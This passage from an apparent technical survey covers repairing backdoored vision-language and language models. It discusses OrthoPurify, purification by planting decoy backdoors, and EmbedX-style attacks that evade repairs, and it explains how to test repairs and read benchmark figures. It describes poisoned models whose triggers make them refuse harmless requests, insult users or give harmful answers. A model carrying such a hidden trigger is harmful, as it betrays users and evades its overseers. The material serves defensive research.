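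Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared how fine-tuning changes an adapter with and without poisoned data. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and found the main directions of each change with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by size. Most directions in the backdoored adapter were within 30 degrees of those in the clean one, but a few were more than 70 degrees away, and removing these few eliminated the backdoor.

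A defender has no clean adapter to compare with, but can make a rough one. The resulting repair, OrthoPurify, has four steps:

1. Take the original public adapter and fine-tune it for eight steps on 64 clean examples.
2. Find the ten main directions of this change and of the suspect adapter's change.
3. Select the directions in the suspect adapter that are more than 50 degrees from the clean ones, and put them in a matrix D.
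4. Subtract the suspect change along those directions:

W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

ΔW is the suspect adapter's change from the original weights. If one row of ΔW is (2, 1, 5) and the only selected direction is (0, 0, 1), removing that direction changes the row to (2, 1, 0). The rough adapter is far from fully trained, but its main directions settle within about two steps, and the comparison uses only those directions.

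The table lists ASR for LLaVA-1.5-7B when it captions COCO photographs. The first four attacks replace the caption with the attacker's phrase, while TrojVLM and VLOOD insert the phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

| Attack | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CLP | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 98.44% | 0.59% | 59.77% | 0% |
| Blended | 97.85% | 93.16% | 86.91% | 51.76% | 0% |
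| WaNet | 98.63% | 96.29% | 52.34% | 26.17% | 0% |
| SSBA | 98.44% | 83.59% | 16.99% | 2.93% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 96.09% | 3.71% | 50.59% | 0% |
| VLOOD | 81.64% | 28.32% | 0.78% | 0.98% | 0% |

Clean fine-tuning left an attack success rate (ASR) above 83% for five of the six attacks. OrthoPurify also reached 0% in the other 18 main tests, which covered question answering and a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In further tests, it left an ASR of 1.56% for one attack on a different kind of adapter. When the backdoor was in the image encoder, the ASR after OrthoPurify was 6.84%, compared with 2.73% on clean images.

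Caption quality usually stayed the same or improved, but question-answering accuracy fell by 8.8 points in the worst case. The repair did not harm the clean models tested, so a defender can use it as a precaution. In a smaller test, eight clean examples were enough to bring the attack success rate to 0%. The number of directions compared matters more than the number of examples, since comparing only three left several backdoors working.

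The main requirement is the original adapter, because without it the defender can't tell what fine-tuning changed. An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. Yang and colleagues countered this by lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees, which still gave an attack success rate of 0%. A defender has to anticipate such an attack, so Yang and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that preserves the model's ordinary performance.

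### Purifying a language model without a clean reference

Defenses for language models often need a second, trustworthy model. *CleanGen* (2024), for example, compares each token's probability with that given by a reference model and replaces suspicious tokens. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) avoid the need for a second model by planting their own backdoors.

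The first step was to locate the backdoor in a poisoned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Each of the model's 32 blocks has an attention module, which passes information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Undoing the poisoned changes to all the attention modules left the backdoor working, but undoing the changes to all the MLPs removed it. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks wasn't enough to remove it, wherever those blocks were. The backdoor has many copies, and a few of them can activate it.

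Their repair looks for channels that any backdoor tends to change:

1. Make six backdoored versions of the suspect model, each with a different trigger and behavior, and train a twin of each on the same clean data without the poison.
2. Subtract each twin's weights from those of its backdoored version. The suspect model's own backdoor is in both, so it mostly cancels out.
3. Score every MLP channel by the average size of its change, plus a small bonus if the changes point the same way across versions.
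4. Reset the highest-scoring channels in each block to random values, 3% of them in the 7B model and 8% in the 13B model.
5. Fine-tune on about 200 clean examples.

The next table lists ASR averaged over five attacks. The triggers either change the tone of the answers or make the model refuse harmless requests. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep the activations of neighboring layers consistent.

| Backdoor and model | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CROW | Li and Kim |
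|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, 7B | 28.16% | 29.96% | 10.94% | 8.66% | 2.10% |
| Tone, 13B | 52.37% | 52.18% | 17.87% | 24.47% | 3.20% |
| Refusal, 7B | 82.01% | 82.66% | 45.64% | 51.40% | 6.67% |
| Refusal, 13B | 84.75% | 87.82% | 61.77% | 68.43% | 26.46% |

Li and Kim's method has the lowest average in every row, but a backdoor with an ASR of 26% still works. The averages for tone also include attacks that barely worked to begin with, some with an ASR below 5%. Li and Kim's example versions pair invented words such as "PurpleWolf" with insults, much like one of the tone attacks in the tests, which may be one reason the repair handles tone better than refusals.

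The bonus for consistent changes contributes little. In a test on refusals, ranking channels only by the size of the change left an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.26%. The full score left 10.66% but preserved slightly more accuracy. Ranking only by consistency left 77.04%. Using several versions helped, lowering ASR from 40.91% with one to 10.66% with six.

Iwahana and colleagues also plant a backdoor, but then train the model to ignore it. They found that different triggers for the same harmful behavior shift the model's activations in similar directions, so unlearning the planted trigger should weaken the unknown one. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut ASR from 83.84% to 1.01% (one of 99 prompts) for a random-string trigger, and from 92.93% to 7.07% for Shakespearean style. The defender has to know what behavior the attacker wants, because a planted backdoor that made the model insult users didn't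 reliably remove one that made it give harmful answers. This is some evidence against Li and Kim's view that backdoors with different behaviors rely on the same mechanism, although the two methods intervene differently.

Some methods reuse ideas from image defenses. *DUP* detects triggered inputs and trains the model to unlearn its responses to them. It resembles TTBD but changes weights by training instead of pruning. *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on less than 10% of the training data and merges it with the suspect model.

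An attacker can avoid many repairs by placing the backdoor in a part of the model that those repairs don't change. EmbedX stores its trigger in the word vectors at the model's input. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a repair that corrects only the fine-tuned layers left the attack success rate at or near 100% in three of six tests and eliminated the backdoor in one. Li and Kim's repair resets only MLP channels, and the five attacks they tested don't include EmbedX.

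### Shapley repair of language models

No published study appears to have used neuron-level Shapley estimates to repair a backdoored large language model. The nearest work, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), is about ordinary pruning. It approximates Shapley values for attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module, in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, using only single heads and pairs to keep the number of calculations manageable. Pruning heads probably wouldn't remove the backdoors that Li and Kim studied, because those depend on the MLPs.

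Shapley estimation already takes noticeable computing time for image networks, and it takes much more for language models. LLaMA-2-7B has 11,008 MLP channels in each of its 32 blocks, or about 352,000 in total. Removing channels in fifty orders, stopping each time after 1% of them, would take about 176,000 measurements of ASR. At ten seconds each, the measurements would take 20 days, and about 60% of the channels would never have been removed. A defender could save time by checking only the first few words of each answer, where refusals usually appear, as BEAT does.

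Neurons that can substitute for each other would still be a problem if measurement were faster. If a few blocks can each sustain the backdoor alone, nearly every recorded contribution will be zero. Trigger inversion is also a poor way to get the triggered prompts needed for the estimate.

Treating each block as one player would reduce the number of players from 352,000 to 32. But blocks that can all carry the backdoor would get similar Shapley values, so the ranking would barely help a defender choose which to remove. Li and Kim had planted the backdoor themselves, so they could undo the poisoned part of each block and leave the rest intact. A defender who instead removed 12 whole MLPs would probably ruin the model.

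## Testing whether a repair worked and what it cost

Researchers can measure attack success rates because they plant the backdoors and know the triggers. A defender who has repaired a downloaded model has no known trigger to test it with, and an inverted trigger can mislead them, as in the earlier face recognition example. They can still test the repair method on a known backdoor, measure its effect on a clean model, and monitor the repaired model in use.

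### Planting a known backdoor

A planted backdoor is useful for tuning a repair, as suggested earlier. To test the repair, the defender should fix the settings first and then use a different backdoor:

1. Get a model with the same architecture as the suspect one and, as far as possible, the same training.
2. Plant a backdoor in it and measure its ASR before doing anything else.
3. Run the repair with the same settings and the same amount of clean data as on the suspect model.
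4. Measure clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy on images that played no part in training or repair.
5. Repeat with other kinds of trigger, including a faint overlay on the whole image.

The second step matters because attacks sometimes fail. Xu and colleagues trained eleven WaNet models with BackdoorBench's settings, changing only the random seed. Three of the models had normal clean accuracy but an ASR between 37% and 75% before any defense. A low ASR after repairing one of these would be weak evidence that the repair works.

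In the third step, the clean images must not overlap with the ones the attacker altered. In an early version of their experiments, Xu and colleagues mistakenly trained the repairs on the same images that the attacker had mislabeled, now with correct labels. Repairs removed the backdoor in 47 of 48 cases. After they drew the clean images independently, the number fell to 37. For one form of fine-pruning, it fell from 18 of 32 to zero.

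A repair that removes a backdoor planted as a test may not remove the attacker's. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning each brought ASR to 5% or less on all eleven BadNets models that Xu and colleagues tested, but on none of their eight Blended models. The average ASR on the Blended models after repair was 87.5%, 67.6% and 13.0%, respectively.

The outcome can also depend on how the backdoored model was trained. With the same share of clean data, fine-tuning left an average ASR of 1.5% on BackdoorBench's BadNets models and 36.9% on models that Xu and colleagues trained for fewer passes at a higher learning rate. When they copied BackdoorBench's training recipe, fine-tuning worked on their models too. Changing the learning rate alone was not enough, and they don't know which difference was responsible. A defender rarely knows how a downloaded model was trained, so it makes sense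 to test a repair on models trained in more than one way.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because there is little reason to trust a repair against an unknown trigger if it can't remove a backdoor triggered by a simple patch from a similar model.

### Repeating the test

Abad and colleagues ran each defense ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, using one network and one poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable across runs for most defenses, but attack success rate (ASR) varied so widely for more than half of them that a single run could be very misleading about how well they work.

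Even several successful runs leave a lot of uncertainty about a repair. If it works in five runs out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. After eleven out of eleven, the limit is 24%. An occasional failure may not be obvious from the average ASR, so the defender should look at every run. Running more seeds only accounts for chance differences between runs, and doesn't test whether the repair works on other kinds of trigger.

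### What the repair costs a clean model

Xu and colleagues test whether the accuracy a model loses in a repair comes from removing the backdoor, as is usually assumed. They train a twin model with the same recipe and seed but without the poisoned data, then apply the same defense to it. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container on a scale.

Their BackdoorBench twins were trained on slightly poisoned data because the software doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero. They poisoned ten of the 50,000 images and accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. For BadNets, ten images had almost no effect. For Blended, ten images produced an ASR of 11% to 16%, so they poisoned only one.

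The table lists the percentage points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, averaged over up to eleven seeds. SAU and I-BAU search for harmful changes to images and train the model to resist them. ABL trains a new model and makes it unlearn the examples that look poisoned.

| Defense | Loss on the BadNets model | Loss on the clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
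| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 |

The clean twin lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points under seven of the eight defenses. The eighth, ABL, ruined it because the clean training set had no poisoned examples to find, so the method unlearned ordinary ones. Fine-pruning lost the twin a point, which testing only the backdoored model would not have shown.

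Xu and colleagues advise against treating the difference between the first and second columns as the performance lost by removing the backdoor. The backdoored models started about two points below their twins, and a defense may affect a weaker model differently. They demonstrated the problem with clean models that they had weakened on purpose. The defenses largely made up the deficit when it came from wrong labels, but not when it came from too little training data.

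The twin's loss is most useful to someone who isn't sure that their model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × loss on a clean model + p × loss on a backdoored model

With p = 0.1, fine-tuning would lose 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 1.01, or about 0.2 points, and fine-pruning about 0.9. Fine-pruning loses fewer points only when p is above roughly 43%. This calculation is specific to BadNets. Xu and colleagues found no statistically reliable reversals of this kind for WaNet or Blended.

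Repairing a model only when a detector finds a backdoor avoids most of this accuracy loss, but a false alarm can still harm a clean model. In a separate set of 14 clean CIFAR-10 models, Neural Cleanse wrongly found a backdoor in four and lowered the accuracy of each by 2.8 to 3.7 points, compared with the loss of under 1% mentioned earlier.

The accuracy lost in a repair also depends on the amount of clean data. Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning on ten models without a backdoor, removing 30% of the channels each time. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the training data, 2.17 with 5% and 0.28 with all of it. Accuracy losses from papers that allow different amounts of clean data are therefore not comparable.

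For fine-tuning, the loss first grew with more data, from 0.28 points at 1% to 1.06 at 10%, and disappeared at 100%. With a fixed number of passes, more data also means more training steps, so the weights change more. Although the loss was small at 1%, fine-tuning with that much data removed none of the ten corresponding backdoors. With all the data, it removed all ten.

Someone with only a finished model can't train its exact twin, but for some defenses an independently trained clean model with the same architecture and training recipe is a fair substitute. In BackdoorBench, the result from a single substitute differed from the twin's by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. The difference was more than 1.5 points for ANP, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, so a defender would need to average several models. This check measures a repair's side effects but can't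 show whether the repair removes a backdoor.

### Three attacks that start from weak models

BackdoorBench doesn't finish training its WaNet and Input-Aware models, so fine-tuning can raise their accuracy. The cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training usually starts with a high rate and ends with a low one, which lets the network settle and often adds a few points of accuracy.

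BackdoorBench trains its CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and for most attacks the learning rate falls gradually to near zero. For WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP (which reduces the number of colors in an image), the rate is set to drop only after 100, 200, 300 and 400 epochs, so it stays at 0.01 throughout training. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench had kept this schedule from the attacks' original code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

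To test whether the schedule matters, the researchers swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the effect on clean twins, averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Attack settings | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defense | Change after the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as published | Stays at 0.01 | 91.50% | +1.84 points |
| WaNet, changed | Falls | 94.18% | −0.78 points |
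| BadNets, as published | Falls | 93.71% | −0.50 points |
| BadNets, changed | Stays at 0.01 | 91.09% | +2.08 points |

The accuracy gains vary with the learning rate rather than the attack. They also appear in models with no working backdoor, so removing a backdoor can't be the cause. But the repairs do more than finish the interrupted learning-rate schedule. Fine-tuning raised the WaNet twin's accuracy by about two points, and three quarters of that rise came in the first five epochs, before the repair's own learning rate had fallen much.

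This affects several published accuracy figures. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose a defense, and found two whose claims of costless repair depend on these attacks:

- **TSBD**, which resets selected weights and then fine-tunes, reported an average accuracy of 91.70% over eight attacks, above the 91.34% of the undefended models. Without WaNet and Input-Aware, the average is 91.21%, below the undefended 91.46%.
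- **CGD**, which uses a vision-language model to pick out clean images for fine-tuning, reported gains of 3.4 points for WaNet and 3.6 for Input-Aware. When Xu and colleagues ran it on WaNet, accuracy rose by 3.69 points on the backdoored models and by 2.43 on the clean twins. About two thirds of the gain therefore had nothing to do with the backdoor.

The evidence is weaker for Input-Aware than for WaNet. A better training schedule raised the accuracy of Input-Aware models from 91.21% to 93.09%, but the team couldn't produce a comparable model without the backdoor, because the network learned the trigger from as few as ten poisoned images.

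The same two attacks also raise the average accuracy reported for ULRL, though the claim that ULRL loses little accuracy doesn't depend on them. The comparison between TTBD and fine-pruning, described earlier, has the same problem. The problem doesn't show in the defense effectiveness rate, because that rate counts any gain in accuracy as zero loss. It also doesn't affect rankings of defenses against a single attack, since every defense starts from the same model.

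### Watching the repaired model

A detector that keeps running after the repair can provide evidence from real triggers. In the earlier example, 1% of 10,000 inputs carried a trigger and the detector flagged about 590. If the same traffic arrives each day and the repair works, triggered inputs should behave much like clean ones, and the detector should flag only about 500 a day. Chance typically moves the daily count by about 22 in either direction, so a drop of 90 would stand out.

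If only 0.1% of inputs contain triggers, the expected drop is nine a day, and the defender would need about 53 days to distinguish it from chance with confidence similar to that of a three-standard-deviation test. Ordinary traffic is likely to change by more than nine a day over that time.

The flagged rate can also fall because the attacker has stopped or because the repair has changed how the detector responds to clean inputs. The defender should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on trusted images again after the repair.

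Comparing the old and repaired models on the same flagged inputs is more direct. The old model can run offline, where nobody acts on its outputs. If the old model labels a picture "airplane", the repaired model labels it "dog", and a person sees a dog, the repair has probably corrected a triggered input. If both models label it "airplane", the backdoor may have survived. This comparison also works on inputs saved before the repair, as long as the repair didn't use them. It can't reveal a trigger that the attacker hasn't used yet or one that the detector misses.

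### How researchers test defenses

Defenders can't always rely on published results to reduce this work, because the tests often don't resemble their situation. Abad and colleagues found this in a review of 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences.

Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, according to the review's introduction. Its conclusion describes the same figure as the share tested only on those datasets, but the introduction's version seems safer because most papers used three datasets. Only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

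About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who designs the backdoor with the defense in mind (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). These figures contradict the introduction's claim that such tests almost never happen. Considering an adaptive attacker doesn't guarantee a demanding test, because the attack may be weak.

Only about 5% of the 183 papers reported running time. At AI conferences, about 65% reported attack success rate (ASR) and 48% reported clean accuracy, compared with about 80% and 39% at security conferences. Some of the missing figures may come from detection papers, which often use other measures. But when a repair paper omits clean accuracy, readers can't tell whether the repair ruined the model. Nine papers measured how well the attacks they used were hidden. The five most common test attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

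On the positive side, about 80% of the papers provide code, so a defender can often run the method on their own model.

### The same defenses on harder datasets

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defenses against five attacks on four network architectures. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a small disturbance that also causes errors in ordinary models, and Narcissus leaves every label correct. The experiments took more than 170 days of computing time.

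The table gives results at a training poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over the attacks and networks for which each defense finished. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR). Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network during training and then replaces that part. Meta-Sift selects a clean subset of the data before training.

| Defense | When it acts | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
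|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | After training | 64.5% / 33.2% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| I-BAU | After training | 40.2% / 24.6% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
| SCALE-UP | In use | 63.2% / 62.4% | 19.6% / 84.7% |
| BaDExpert | In use | 82.1% / 73.9% | 76.8% / 57.3% |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 55.2% / 18.1% | 14.6% / 2.9% |
| Meta-Sift | Before training | 12.3% / 22.7% | 70.8% / 0.2% |

On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift combined high accuracy with a low attack success rate. Meta-Sift needs the training data, so someone who has only a downloaded model can't use it. It also ruined the CIFAR-100 models, so success on a large dataset doesn't guarantee success on a smaller one.

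Some ASR figures don't measure a backdoor. After NAD, the ImageNet-1K models had an accuracy of 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Their average ASR was 50% even when the training set contained no poison. A ruined network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise. This may explain the 50% average.

Other averages include attacks that hardly worked before any defense, so an ASR measured after a defense means little without the ASR before it. On undefended models, AdvDoor's ASR was at most 0.07% on ImageNet-1K, and WaNet's was between 34% and 48% on CIFAR-100.

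Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice. They acknowledge that this probably made several defenses look worse than they could be. The results reliably indicate how a defense performs when someone runs its code unchanged on a new dataset, but they may understate what it can achieve after careful tuning. For example, NAD's collapse on ImageNet-1K may be due to its settings.

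### Whether ASR is fair to detectors

SCALE-UP and BaDExpert flag inputs but don't change the model, so any triggered input they let through can still activate the backdoor. Suppose a detector rejects 950 of 1,000 triggered inputs, and the model assigns the target label to 45 of the remaining 50. The attack success rate (ASR) after the defense could be reported as 4.5% of all triggered inputs or as 90% of those the detector accepted.

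Abad and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered inputs "fed to a poisoned model" that activate the backdoor, but it is unclear whether this includes inputs the detector rejects. They interpret SCALE-UP's high ASR as a sign that backdoors remain active on the inputs it doesn't filter out. If they counted only inputs that passed the filter, the ASRs of 62.4% and 73.9% on CIFAR-100 are weak evidence of how many attacks the detectors stopped.

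Another result casts doubt on the ImageNet-1K figures. SCALE-UP's average ASR on that dataset was 33.4% even with no poison in the training set, so something other than a backdoor must have produced it. An undefended model without a backdoor should give the target label to very few triggered images, and rejecting some of those images can't increase the number of successes.

The detectors may also have performed badly. A default threshold that suits CIFAR-10 may not suit a dataset with 100 or 1,000 classes, and the low accuracy for SCALE-UP could mean that it rejected many clean images. For a fair comparison, researchers could set every detector to reject the same share of clean inputs, such as 5%, and report the share of all triggered inputs that pass the detector and receive the target label. They can use the same measure for a repair, with no inputs rejected.

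### What testing can't rule out

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) and *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) both report reactivating backdoors that a repair had apparently removed, as do Yang and colleagues. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

### A checklist

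Before relying on a published defense, a defender can look for the following in the paper:

- ASR before the defense as well as after it, with a strong attack to begin with.
- The number of clean images per class, and where they came from.
- Results on a model without a backdoor.
- Several seeds, with the spread of the results.
- At least one faint, image-wide trigger and one attacker who knows the defense.
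- Settings that the researchers chose without measuring ASR on the test set.

The next table covers the defender's own tests.

| Test | Encouraging result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a patch, an overlay and a warp in separate similar models and repair each | ASR falls from above 90% to about the level of a clean model, and most triggered images get their true label | One trigger survives, or the backdoor was weak before the repair |
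| Repeat with at least five seeds | Every run succeeds | A good average hides a failed run |
| Repair a clean model with the same settings | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls by several points, or rises because the model was under-trained |
| Measure accuracy for each class on unused images | No class loses much | The suspected target class loses accuracy, or the model stops predicting it |
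| Run trigger inversion on the repaired model | No class has an unusually small trigger | A new small trigger leads to the same class |
| Compare the old and repaired models on flagged inputs | People agree with the repaired model's new labels | Both models give the same wrong label |
| Track the flagged share of live inputs | It stays near the false-alarm rate on trusted images | It rises, or most flagged inputs have one label |
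| Repeat the tests after any later change to the weights | Results stay the same | ASR rises on a model with a planted backdoor after the same change |
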